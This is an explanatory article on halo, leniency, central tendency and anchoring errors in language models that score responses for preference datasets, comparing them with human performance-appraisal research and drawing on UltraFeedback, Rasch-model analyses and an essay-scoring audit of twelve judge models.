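# Halo, leniency and central tendency errors in language models used as preference raters

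## Rating errors and how a language model produces preference labels

A judge model is a language model used to score or compare pieces of text, usually answers written by other models. Developers turn its verdicts into preference labels, which record that one response to a prompt is better than another and are used to train a model to give better responses or to compare finished models. People originally did this work, but judge models are faster and cheaper, and some large public datasets of preference labels now rely on them entirely. Psychologists who study performance appraisal, the rating of employees at work, have known since the 1920s that human raters make systematic errors. Raters let one impression influence their scores on every criterion (halo), rate too kindly or too harshly (leniency and severity), and keep to the middle of the scale (central tendency) or some other narrow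 part of it (range restriction). Their ratings can also shift towards a number or example they saw earlier (anchoring).

A judge might score two answers to the same question from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty about uncertainty, and helpfulness, and give both answers a 4 on every criterion. Their averages are then tied, but the training pipeline still needs one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Its designers can drop the pair, pick a winner at random, or try to get a finer score from the judge. The eight scores would look the same whether the answers were equally good, the judge had based all four of each answer's scores on one favourable impression, or it gave a 4 to nearly everything.

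### The five errors

The following tables use invented scores from 1 to 5. "Reference" is the score a panel of careful experts would give.

Halo error occurs when a general impression influences ratings on separate criteria, so that the ratings correlate more strongly than the qualities they measure. Here, response A reads well but contains a false claim, while response B is accurate but clumsy.

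| Criterion | A, reference | A, judge | B, reference | B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Truthfulness | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Helpfulness | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The judge puts A ahead on all four criteria, although the experts put B ahead on two. Qualities can also be correlated in fact, which is called true halo. An answer full of mistakes is seldom helpful, so a judge that marks it down for both truthfulness and helpfulness has done nothing wrong. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson distinguished strong and weak forms of the halo error. In the strong form, the general impression changes a rating even though the rater had enough information to judge that criterion by itself. In the weak form, it affects the rating only where the evidence is ambiguous. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980)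 reports that Nisbett and Wilson held that only an experiment can demonstrate the strong form.

Leniency and severity mean scoring systematically above or below a reference standard.

| Response | Reference | Lenient judge | Severe judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Both judges rank the three responses correctly. The definition of leniency needs the reference column because a high average rating is not an error when the responses are good. Most of the studies that Saal and colleagues reviewed had no such reference and compared the average rating with the midpoint of the scale instead. This assumes that average performance is at the midpoint, but employers select and train their staff to perform better than that.

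Central tendency means bunching scores around the middle of the scale and avoiding its ends.

| Response | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Range restriction means using only a narrow part of the scale, wherever on the scale it lies.

| Response | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
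| Judge | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Central tendency always restricts the range of ratings, but this judge restricts the range without showing central tendency. Saal and colleagues warned against treating the two terms as synonyms. Ratings that cluster around a generous average separate good from bad as poorly as ratings that cluster around 3, but a check for central tendency alone would not detect the problem.

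Anchoring occurs when a number or example seen earlier pulls a later rating toward it. The judge in this table scores the same response three times.

| What the judge saw first | Score for the response |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| A sample answer with a score of 5 | 4 |
| A sample answer with a score of 1 | 2 |

Anchoring comes from research on how people estimate quantities and is not among the errors in the 1980 review. The most similar errors in that review are the "first and last impressions" error and the contrast effect, in which a mediocre performance looks worse beside a brilliant one. Anchoring matters for judge models because their prompts often contain sample scores or several responses.

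### Where the terms come from

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike described halo in 1920, after studying the ratings that officers gave to their subordinates. Scores for traits as different as physique and intelligence were more closely correlated than the traits themselves plausibly could be. He blamed a tendency to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, states that a judge rates people he likes high in all favourable abilities and people he dislikes low in all of them. Kingsbury added two more errors in 1922: scoring everyone high or low, and a "fear of making distinctions". Kneeland supplied the word "lenient" in 1929 and Ford the word "severe" in 1931.

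Half a century later, the terms were familiar, but researchers had not agreed on how to measure the errors. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles published in three psychology journals between 1975 and 1977, and found four ways of measuring halo, three of measuring leniency, and four of measuring central tendency or range restriction. One researcher measured halo by the correlation between criteria, another by how few underlying factors explained the scores, and a third by how little a rater's scores for one person varied across criteria. The fourth method of measuring halo tested whether particular raters favoured particular people across all criteria, but other researchers used the same statistic to measure disagreement between raters.

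The choice of measure could decide the result. In one study by the same three psychologists, police sergeants rated their subordinates on two kinds of form. On graphic scales, the rater marks a labelled line. On mixed standard scales, the rater reads shuffled descriptions of good, average and poor work and says whether the person is better than, equal to or worse than each. The graphic scales had less halo when it was measured by the correlations between criteria, the mixed standard scales had less when it was measured by the spread of scores across criteria, and a factor analysis showed no difference. The result for leniency also depended on the measure. A claim that a judge model "shows halo" therefore means little unless the reader knows which statistic was used.

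Judge models remove one of the obstacles that Saal and colleagues described. Their ideal study has every rater score every person on every criterion, so that researchers can tell a harsh rater from a weak performer. This design is seldom feasible with human raters outside a laboratory, but with judge models it only requires more computing time.

### Three ways to get a label

In pointwise rating, the judge scores each response in a separate call that includes the prompt but not the other response or its score. The pipeline then computes s(A) − s(B) and prefers A if the result is positive, prefers B if it is negative, and records a tie if it is zero. When there are several criteria, the pipeline usually averages each response's scores before subtracting. Subtraction cancels constant leniency, since (s(A) + 1) − (s(B) + 1) equals s(A) − s(B), except at the top of the scale. If two responses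 deserve 4 and 5 on a five-point scale and the judge adds a point wherever it can, both receive 5 and the pair is recorded as a tie even though one response is better.

The mathematics of training on the labels has the same property. Most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that A beats B as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is a hidden quality score that training tries to estimate. Adding a constant to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, as Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues note in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026). It follows that a preference label carries no information about absolute quality. Two poor answers can yield the same label as two excellent ones.

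In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses together and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Without a scale, leniency and central tendency can't occur in the ordinary sense, though a judge can still declare ties too often or too rarely. A general impression can still settle the whole comparison, and the order of the responses can matter. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested SteamSHP, an open model that reads two responses and picks one, on human-labelled pairs. On one dataset, it agreed with the humans 72.0% of the time when the response they preferred came first and 38.8% of the time when it came second. The usual precautions are to run each comparison in both orders and average the results, as *UltraFeedback* did with SteamSHP, or to shuffle the order, as it did when GPT-4 was the judge.

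In joint rating, the judge sees several responses in one prompt and gives each a separate score. The pipeline then subtracts the scores, as it does with pointwise ratings. The judge can hold all the responses to one standard because it sees them side by side, but each score may depend on the other responses in the prompt, and earlier scores can anchor later ones.

### UltraFeedback, step by step

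The UltraFeedback dataset (Cui and colleagues, 2023) combined joint rating with separate criteria. Its judge was GPT-4, which later models have long since surpassed, so the procedure is dated. The labels are still in use, and *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) describes UltraFeedback as a widely used open preference dataset.

1. They gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets.
2. For each instruction they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write a response. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models, so the four responses tended to differ in quality.
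3. They put the instruction and all four responses into one prompt and asked GPT-4 to score a single aspect. Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness each had a prompt of their own, which makes sixteen scores per instruction.
4. Each prompt described in words what every score from 1 to 5 meant. For instruction-following, 1 stood for no alignment with the task and 5 for meeting all requirements. A response earned 3 if, for example, it met the goal but neglected the restrictions.
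5. GPT-4 also wrote a short rationale for each score.

In one published example, GPT-4 rated four answers to a question about the best time of day to take vitamin D. For instruction-following, it gave 3 to the answer from Falcon-40B-Instruct, 4 to its own answer, and 5 to the answers from LLaMA2-70B-Chat and UltraLM-13B. It judged that its own answer needed more detail. Because the top two answers tie on this aspect, a preference label for that pair has to come from the other three aspects.

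The aspects overlap, which makes it harder to test for halo. In the versions of these prompts that Melikidze and colleagues reprint, an answer that is confident and entirely wrong gets a 1 for honesty, and the two lowest helpfulness scores are reserved for answers with errors. Under these instructions, a factual mistake should lower the scores for truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, so some of the correlation between them is true halo that the prompts build in.

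To train a reward model, a model that learns to predict preferences, Cui and colleagues averaged the four aspect scores of each response and compared the averages. Four responses make six pairs, so the instructions could have produced about 384,000 pairs. The training set held 340,025. Ties probably account for much of the shortfall, since a tied pair has no winner to learn from. The training formula also used the size of the gap:

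loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m),

where σ is the function that turns a difference into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model and m is the rescaled difference between the two averages. The reward model had to separate a pair further when GPT-4 had scored it further apart. Bunched scores could thus affect the training even where they left the winner unchanged.

Most later users took a simpler form of the data, with one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, made such pairs to train a chatbot by direct preference optimization, a method that raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. They took the response with the highest mean score as chosen. They describe the rejected response in two ways, as a random lower-scoring response and as one of the remaining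 three picked at random. These rules differ when two responses share the top score, the case that opened this section. The first rule never pairs the tied responses, but the second can mark one of them as rejected, and the finished label then looks the same as one from a clear win.

The same responses and the same judge can also yield different labels, depending on which of the judge's scores the pipeline uses. Besides the sixteen aspect scores, GPT-4 had written a general critique of each response separately, ending with an overall score from 1 to 10. The data company Argilla sorted the records by score and noticed a strong mismatch between this overall score and the quality of the chosen responses, both in the original dataset and in the pairs prepared for Zephyr. It published an alternative, listed in Argilla's *preference datasets for dpo*, that picks winners by the average of the four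 aspect ratings.

### How a 2026 successor collects its ratings

ActiveUltraFeedback keeps the four aspects and the written scales but gives up joint rating. Its judge, the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B, sees one response at a time and one aspect per prompt. Melikidze and colleagues tell it to answer with a single digit and no explanation. They do not use the digit as it stands. Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and they read off the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 and compute the expected value:

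score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5).

Suppose the judge puts 80% on 4 and 20% on 5 for one response, and 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 for another. It would write "4" both times, but the expected values are 4.2 and 4.4, so the second response scores higher. The pipeline averages the four aspect scores for each response and labels the one with the higher average as preferred.

In a trial on 60,829 pairs, whole-number scores left 14.7% of the pairs tied and expected values left none, but the share of pairs in which the judge scored the preferred response strictly higher rose only from 75.36% to 76.70%. Letting the judge reason before it answered brought many ties back, because for about 88% of the prompts it then put all its probability on a single digit for every aspect of both responses.

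Melikidze and colleagues attribute the ties to a bias of language models towards high numbers. Their judge's average score was 4.04 over response pairs drawn at random, which is about one point of leniency under the old test of comparing the average with the scale's midpoint. But the responses came from a pool of 30 models, some of them strong, and without reference scores for the same responses, we can't tell how much of that point reflects their quality.

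### What correlation and agreement leave out

Researchers usually check a judge by correlating its scores with human scores. The standard coefficient is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²),

where the xᵢ are the human scores, the yᵢ are the judge's, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The judge's scores enter only as distances from their own average. Add 1 to every score and the average rises by 1 too, so every distance stays as it was. Halving the spread changes nothing either, because the factor of one half appears above and below the line and cancels.

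| Response | Humans | Judge, one point higher | Judge, half the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| L | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| M | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| N | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| Correlation with humans | | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A perfect correlation is thus compatible with leniency and with range restriction. A judge that writes whole numbers cannot shrink the scale that evenly, so it produces ties, which lower the correlation. *Procedures in employment psychology* already addressed this problem by looking for similar averages and a similar spread alongside the correlation.

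Agreement rates, which count how often judge and human pick the same winner, do not show the direction of the judge's errors. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with the individual students 59.7% of the time on average, about as often as the students agreed with one another. On the questions from one test set, the students' majority verdict was a tie in 17.6% of cases, compared with 8.8% for GPT-4 and 1.4% for a second judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, so both models picked a winner in some cases that the students judged a tie.

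The two kinds of check can give different results on which scoring method is better. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, Melikidze and colleagues compared using expected values with taking the most probable digit. Expected values agreed with humans more often (62.7% against 60.4%), but their rank correlation with human judgments was lower (0.67 against 0.70).

Both checks can miss halo because researchers often apply them to a single overall score, and a judge's average across four criteria can be right even when all four ratings are wrong. High agreement between raters doesn't rule out halo either, since raters who share a bias will agree because of it. Saal and colleagues cite a 1975 study by Walter Borman in which training raters to avoid halo appeared to increase accuracy but reduce agreement between raters.

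## Four views on whether judge models err as human raters do

A manager and a judge model can both give mostly 3s and 4s, but possibly for different reasons, and a remedy for one cause may not work for another. Some researchers think that judge models picked up human habits from their training text. Others expect the models to lack the motives behind much human error and to have faults of their own. A third view is that the patterns come from the numbers, labels and layout of the prompt. A fourth is that researchers should stop counting rating errors and test directly whether ratings are accurate. The views are partly compatible, and some papers contain evidence for more than one.

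### Inheritance from human text

In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, the economists Rilke and Sliwka (2026) argue that language models inherit rating errors from human writing. The models learn by predicting text that people wrote. Writing about performance in staff reviews, management messages and public comment on business leaders is mostly positive and often avoids harsh verdicts. A model trained on such text learns that assessments are usually moderate or favourable, and it defaults to such assessments when the task gives it no objective standard.

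GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the 2024 performance of the chief executive of each S&P 500 company, one per prompt, from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding). It gave about 60% of them the middle score and hardly ever used the bottom two. Firms' ratings of their own staff are similar, with most people in the middle category or the one above it.

Saal and colleagues saw a problem with comparing an average rating to the midpoint of the scale, because the people being rated may actually be good at their jobs. That may be true of the heads of America's largest companies, so Rilke and Sliwka also tried a scale on which 1 meant the worst fifth of that group. By definition, 20% of the executives belong in that category, but the model put only 0.2% there, or about one person.

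Something like halo can also come from what a model knows about the world. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model assessed business models after reading that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed them. The famous names shifted the assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points. Some of this shift may be reasonable, since an experienced investor's support is weak evidence that a business is sound.

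The inheritance view is weakened by explaining the pattern after the fact. Rilke and Sliwka compared the model's ratings with human ones but did not trace them to particular training text. Developers also train chat models to be polite and agreeable, which could produce leniency too. Still, the view predicts that judges should err in the same direction as people, most strongly where the standard is vague. When GPT-5-mini rated workers on a typing task with the average result available, it was much less lenient, though it still gave 56.5% of them the middle score on the ordinary scale.

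### Raters with nothing at stake

Many researchers who study performance appraisal think human raters can judge better than their ratings suggest. *Getting Rid of Performance Ratings* (Adler, Campion and colleagues, 2016) records a debate in which one side, including the psychologist Kevin Murphy, argued that ratings fail mainly because of raters' goals and motivation. A manager who gives high scores gets rewards for subordinates, avoids quarrels with them and appears to run a successful team. Few organisations reward accurate ratings or punish inflated ones.

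In motivated error, the rater has a fair idea of the right score but records a different one. In cognitive error, the rater gets the score wrong, for example by forgetting what happened or letting a general impression fill the gaps. A judge model could make cognitive errors without any of a manager's motives.

Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, worked out how large a motivated error should be. Their supervisor cares about two things: the supervisor's own pay, and the subordinate's pay weighted by how much the supervisor likes that person. The firm has some information of its own and cuts the supervisor's pay when the rating departs from it. The supervisor then does best by adding a bias of

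b = η · t / λ,

where η is the liking, t is the amount by which the subordinate's pay rises with each rating point, and λ is the strength of the penalty. With a liking of 0.5, a pay effect of 2 and a penalty of 1, the supervisor adds one point. Doubling the pay effect doubles the bias, and removing it removes the bias. A disliked subordinate has a negative η and loses points. Liking averages zero in the model, so it explains favouritism between people better than it explains leniency towards everyone.

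The model also produces central tendency. Because the firm penalises departures from its own information, the supervisor tries to guess what the firm knows and reports

θ · (observed performance) + (1 − θ) · (expected performance),

before adding any bias. The weight θ falls as the supervisor's observations become less reliable. Excellent work therefore gets too low a rating and poor work too high a one, even if the supervisor has no favourites.

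The main evidence for motivated leniency is *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998), which combined 22 studies (total sample 57,775) that varied the stated purpose of a rating. Ratings for pay, promotion and similar decisions averaged a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or staff development. The gap was larger in workplaces than in laboratories, and larger when practising managers rated real subordinates. However, the gap measures only the leniency that the purpose adds, and ratings for research could still be too high.

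A judge model has no salary or working relationships to protect, so it should lack the added leniency that comes from protecting them. In Rilke and Sliwka's comparison, human raters gave higher scores when they knew a score would set a worker's bonus, but GPT-5-mini did not.

Judges may have other faults instead. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) lists several from earlier research, including favouring responses in certain positions, longer responses and the model's own writing. Favouring its own writing resembles a manager's favouritism, but no one's pay depends on the score, so under Prendergast and Topel's equation the bias would be zero. If the stakes matter only to human raters, telling a judge what its scores are for should change little, and errors from misreading or poor inference should remain.

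### Numbers, labels and layout

A judge model writes its score as text, and it may favour some numbers over others whatever it is rating. Melikidze and colleagues assumed such a bias when they attributed the ties in their data to high numbers. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes earlier work by Asato and colleagues, who asked models for random numbers to estimate which ones they favoured, then used the estimates to correct the models' scores. The models had nothing to rate when they chose the random numbers, so those preferences couldn't be opinions about a response.

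*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports tests that changed the order of the score descriptions, the symbols used for scores, and the reference answers in the judge's prompt. The scores shifted, more in some models than in others. Some of the resulting advice would seem odd for human raters, such as listing the scores from highest to lowest or replacing numbers with letters or Roman numerals, since neither change alters what counts as a good response.

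Human raters seem less sensitive to the form they fill in. Adler and colleagues recount that in 1980 the psychologists Landy and Farr, who had developed rating scales themselves, called for a moratorium on further research into scales because they had found so little benefit from better ones. If changing the symbols removed most of a judge model's errors, those errors would have a different cause from most human rating errors, even if the scores looked alike.

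But the rating format can't explain all of these errors. Rilke and Sliwka used the same five-point scale and labels for ratings of chief executives, job applications and typing work. Scores clustered in the middle for the executives, towards the top for the applications, and in the middle with little leniency for the typing work. A fixed preference for certain numbers would have produced similar patterns in all three. Experiments that vary the format therefore have to vary the material too. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) does this by trying twelve combinations of prompt and scale on both sentiment and toxicity ratings.

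### Accuracy first

In the 2015 debate, Murphy's side also objected to the error measures themselves, because they rest on arbitrary assumptions about how performance is distributed. High scores may reflect a good team, and high correlations between criteria may be real ("true halo"). *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (Murphy, Jako and Anhalt, 1993) proposed a moratorium on halo indices. On this view, researchers should compare a judge's ratings with true scores, usually the pooled ratings of experts who have studied the same material carefully.

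Accuracy has several parts, though, as the psychologist Lee Cronbach showed in a 1954 technical report on how well people predict one another's questionnaire answers. He split the judge's error into four components, which researchers later applied to performance ratings. In the invented example below, a judge scores two responses on two criteria.

| | Truthfulness, experts | Truthfulness, judge | Clarity, experts | Clarity, judge | Average, experts | Average, judge |
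|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response U | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Response V | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4 |

*Elevation* is the difference between the judge's overall average rating and the experts'. The judge's average is 4 and the experts' is 3, so the error is 1. This is leniency in the strict sense, because the experts' ratings serve as a reference.

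*Differential elevation* concerns how far each response scores above or below the overall average. The judge and the experts both score U half a point above and V half a point below, so the error is 0.

*Stereotype accuracy* concerns how far each criterion is above or below the overall average. Both put truthfulness half a point below and clarity half a point above, so the error is again 0. The name comes from Cronbach's original setting, where the term meant knowing how people in general answer each question.

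*Differential accuracy* is how well the judge's scores show which response is strong on which criterion, after those three differences are removed. The experts rate U much higher on clarity than on truthfulness, and V slightly higher on truthfulness than on clarity. The judge rates both responses one point higher on clarity, so its scores don't reflect each one's particular strengths. The remaining error in every score is 1 point in size.

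The components add up to the average squared error:

average (judge − experts)² = E² + average DE² + average SA² + average DA².

Here the four errors are 2, 0, 0 and 2. Their average square is 8 ÷ 4 = 2, which is the sum of the components, 1 + 0 + 0 + 1. Smaller numbers mean greater accuracy, despite the components' names. Cronbach warned that the total alone does not show these differences. A judge may do well on elevation by using the same part of the scale as everyone else, without any special insight.

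He also showed that a narrow range of scores can be the more accurate choice. Suppose the true differences between responses on one criterion have a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's differences correlate with them at .50. If the judge's differences have a standard deviation of s, their average squared error is

s² + 1 − 2 · s · 0.5.

At s = 1, the judge's scores are spread as widely as the true ones, and its error is 1. The error is also 1 at s = 0, where the judge gives everything the same score, and it falls to a minimum of 0.75 at s = 0.5. An uncertain judge therefore reduces its error by bunching its scores, although it would then do worse on an index of range restriction. The supervisors Prendergast and Topel describe compress their reports for a similar reason.

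In *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989), Murphy and Balzer tested whether the traditional error measures could stand in for accuracy. Their meta-analysis of 10 studies with 1,096 participants correlated measures of halo, leniency and range restriction with Cronbach's four components of accuracy. The average correlation was .05, so one measure accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in the other. Even at the 90th percentile of the estimates, the corrected correlation was only .11. They found no conditions under which the link was stronger and advised against using error measures as indirect indicators of accuracy.

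The laboratory study *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations* found that the relationship between several error measures and accuracy depended on how much true halo the performances contained.

Measuring accuracy directly takes more work. For *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Walter Borman had fourteen experts rate taped performances in two jobs. The experts agreed closely, with a median reliability of .97, so Borman used their average ratings as true scores and compared the ratings of 146 students with them. Few organisations could do this for their own staff, but developers of judge models can do it more easily.

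Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that agreement with human scores proves little when those scores may not measure what researchers want. Their example is SummEval, a widely used collection of human ratings of text summaries. Its annotators rated five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5, but later studies asked judge models to rate summaries one at a time or in pairs, sometimes with different scales and definitions of fluency. A disagreement with the annotators could therefore come from the changed task as easily as from the judge.

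*From Text to Insight* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026, *Personnel Psychology*) compared five models with human raters on 744 written products of knowledge work, using outside experts as the standard. The models were GPT-4, GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek v3, released between 2023 and 2025. The best model's ratings correlated .62 with the experts' consensus, compared with .50 for the human raters' pooled ratings. An earlier version from 2024 tested only GPT-4.

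Newer models agreed better with the experts and showed very little halo, while GPT-4 had a reported 35.6% decline under halo effects. All five models learned from large amounts of human text, so if judges inherit halo from it, later training must be able to remove most of it. Accuracy also improved as halo declined, which we would not expect from Murphy and Balzer's results for human raters. But these are only five models, they differ in many other ways, and the correlation of .62 does not measure elevation or spread.

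### Where the views part

To tell whether a judge's errors are inherited from human raters or caused by the rating format, researchers can change the scale and check whether the errors persist. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* swaps the meanings of the numbers and converts the results back to a common scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, 1 would become the best score. If a judge that had given a response a 4 follows the descriptions, it should now give a 2, which converts back to 4. If it favours the number 4 itself, it will give a 4 again, which converts to 2. An inherited reluctance to criticise should survive the swap, because the judge can express the same lenient verdict with a different number. The comparison also needs repeated ratings on the unchanged scale, since a judge's scores may vary between runs.

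It is harder to tell whether the apparent errors go beyond what true differences between the responses would explain. In essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* attributes most of the raw correlation between traits to writers who are good at several things at once. The 2026 audit reports that, even after a statistical correction for this, the same human raters had halo correlations of .00 to .26 in one analysis and .36 to .59 in another. Comparing halo in judge models and people therefore requires the same essays, criteria and analysis for both.

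Whether an error alters preferences depends on which of Cronbach's components it affects. When a pipeline compares average scores, differences between criteria average out and elevation cancels out, so only an error in differential elevation can reverse the label. In the example above, the judge was lenient and missed each response's strengths, but it correctly preferred U on average. A label based on truthfulness alone would be wrong, because the experts preferred V on that criterion. General leniency, inherited or not, should therefore have little effect on preferences away from the top of the scale. A preference for longer answers or for the judge's own writing can reverse the label by raising one response above another.

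The views also disagree about whether remedies designed for human raters should reduce the errors in judge models. Adler and colleagues report that neither behavioural scales nor rater training markedly improved ratings in organisations. Murphy argued that this is because both remedies assume raters lack knowledge or tools, when they mostly lack a reason to be accurate. If that is right, the same remedies could work better on a judge model, which has no motive to ignore them. If judge models learn vague expectations from text, concrete standards should help by replacing those expectations. If the rating format causes the errors, changing its symbols may help as much as a carefully written description. Researchers who put accuracy first would check each remedy against true scores, because raters told to avoid high scores tend to give lower ones, which may be no closer to the truth.

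## Leniency and severity: how far judges' average scores differ

If one judge gives an average score of 4.2 and another an average of 3.1, the second may be stricter, or it may have seen worse answers or applied harder criteria. The many-facet Rasch model separates these possibilities. It extends a model of test results in which a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, describe the version for ratings. With "quality" in place of a person's proficiency, it is

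ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − step threshold.

### How the Rasch model works

Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below it. The ratio Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁ is the odds of the rater giving k rather than k − 1. The logarithm of these odds is measured in logits. At 0 logits the two scores are equally likely, and above 0 the higher score is more likely.

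Quality is how good the response is, whoever rates it. Criterion difficulty is how hard it is to score high on that criterion with any rater. Rater severity is how strictly a rater scores everything. The step threshold is how hard it is to get from score k − 1 to score k. The steps need not be equal, since raters may give a 4 fairly readily but almost never give a 5.

Suppose two raters score the same response on a scale from 1 to 5. Its quality is 1, the criterion difficulty is 0, and the four thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The mild rater has a severity of 0 and the strict rater a severity of 1. For the step from 3 to 4, the model gives

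mild rater: 1 − 0 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5

strict rater: 1 − 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5.

The mild rater is therefore 1.65 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3, and the strict rater is 0.61 times as likely. Repeating the calculation for all four steps gives the probability of each score.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild rater | 0.5% | 5.7% | 25.7% | 42.4% | 25.7% | 3.9 |
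| Strict rater | 5.4% | 24.4% | 40.3% | 24.4% | 5.4% | 3.0 |

For a weaker response with a quality of 0, the averages are 3.0 and 2.1, so the raters still rank the two responses in the same order. For an excellent response with a quality of 4, the averages are 4.9 and 4.8. The raters differ by one logit in all three cases, but their averages are closer near the top of the scale because scores cannot exceed the maximum.

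Software estimates all the terms together from a table of ratings, which works only if the raters have scored enough of the same responses. The scale has no natural zero, so researchers have to choose one, such as the average rater or a set of human scores, and every severity figure is relative to that choice.

Raters can still disagree after differences in severity are removed. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, once for eight human raters and once for 17 small open language models. The two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of only .37. The correlation was higher, at .69, between three expert raters and the seven largest language models.

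### Twelve judges on the same essays

The audit *LLM Judges as Raters*, by the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, applied the Rasch model to 12 judges from four providers. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting any scores. The judges rated 2,377 student essays, of which 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, and 1,400 were English essays from a 2012 scoring competition. Each judge scored every essay three times, except that one judge became unavailable before the English round.

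ENEM essays receive 0 to 200 points, in steps of 40, on each of five competencies, for a total of up to 1,000. The table shows five of the 12 judges.

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 |

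The most lenient and the most severe judge were 219 points apart on the same essays, or about 44 points per competency, which is more than one full step. All 12 correlations lay between .47 and .56. Anyone choosing a judge by correlation would slightly prefer Sonnet 4.6 to Llama 3.3 and would not learn that Sonnet scores far lower. Amazon's Nova Lite averaged 148 points below the human scores. If the pass mark is 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human scores but failed under Nova Lite's.

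Eleven of the 12 judges were harsher than the human reference, which is a single score per essay taken from public essay-correction websites, with no record of who gave it. If the human graders were generous, all the judges would look severe. The 219-point spread is measured between the judges, so it doesn't depend on the reference.

The English essays provide a better human standard because two trained raters scored each one independently. All 11 remaining judges were stricter than these raters on all four sets of essays. As a share of the score range, the two humans' averages differed by 0.7 to 1.0%, while those of the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 15 to 33%. A group of 11 naturally spans a wider range than a pair, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the two humans' did.

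A judge's severity on one task poorly predicted its severity on another. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge in Portuguese, but in English its scores were lower than the human raters' by about 19% of the scoring range. Asking for a single overall score on the ENEM essays, instead of five separate ones, also made some judges stricter and others more lenient. Repeating the ratings didn't reduce the bias, because each judge mostly repeated its own.

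Sunkavalli also tested whether severity misleads people who rank judges by agreement with humans. The ranking used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Unlike a correlation, it usually falls when a judge scores everything too low, so a good but strict judge might rank below a worse one. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the judge's scores on the other half, and ranked the judges again. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was .029, far below the .107 that chance could produce. The test therefore gave no evidence that severity distorts the ranking, although it could not have detected reversals much smaller than .11.

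### New versions and reworded rubrics

Severity also changed when a provider replaced a model with a newer one. In the audit's five comparisons, a positive number means the newer model was more lenient on the ENEM essays.

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
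| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

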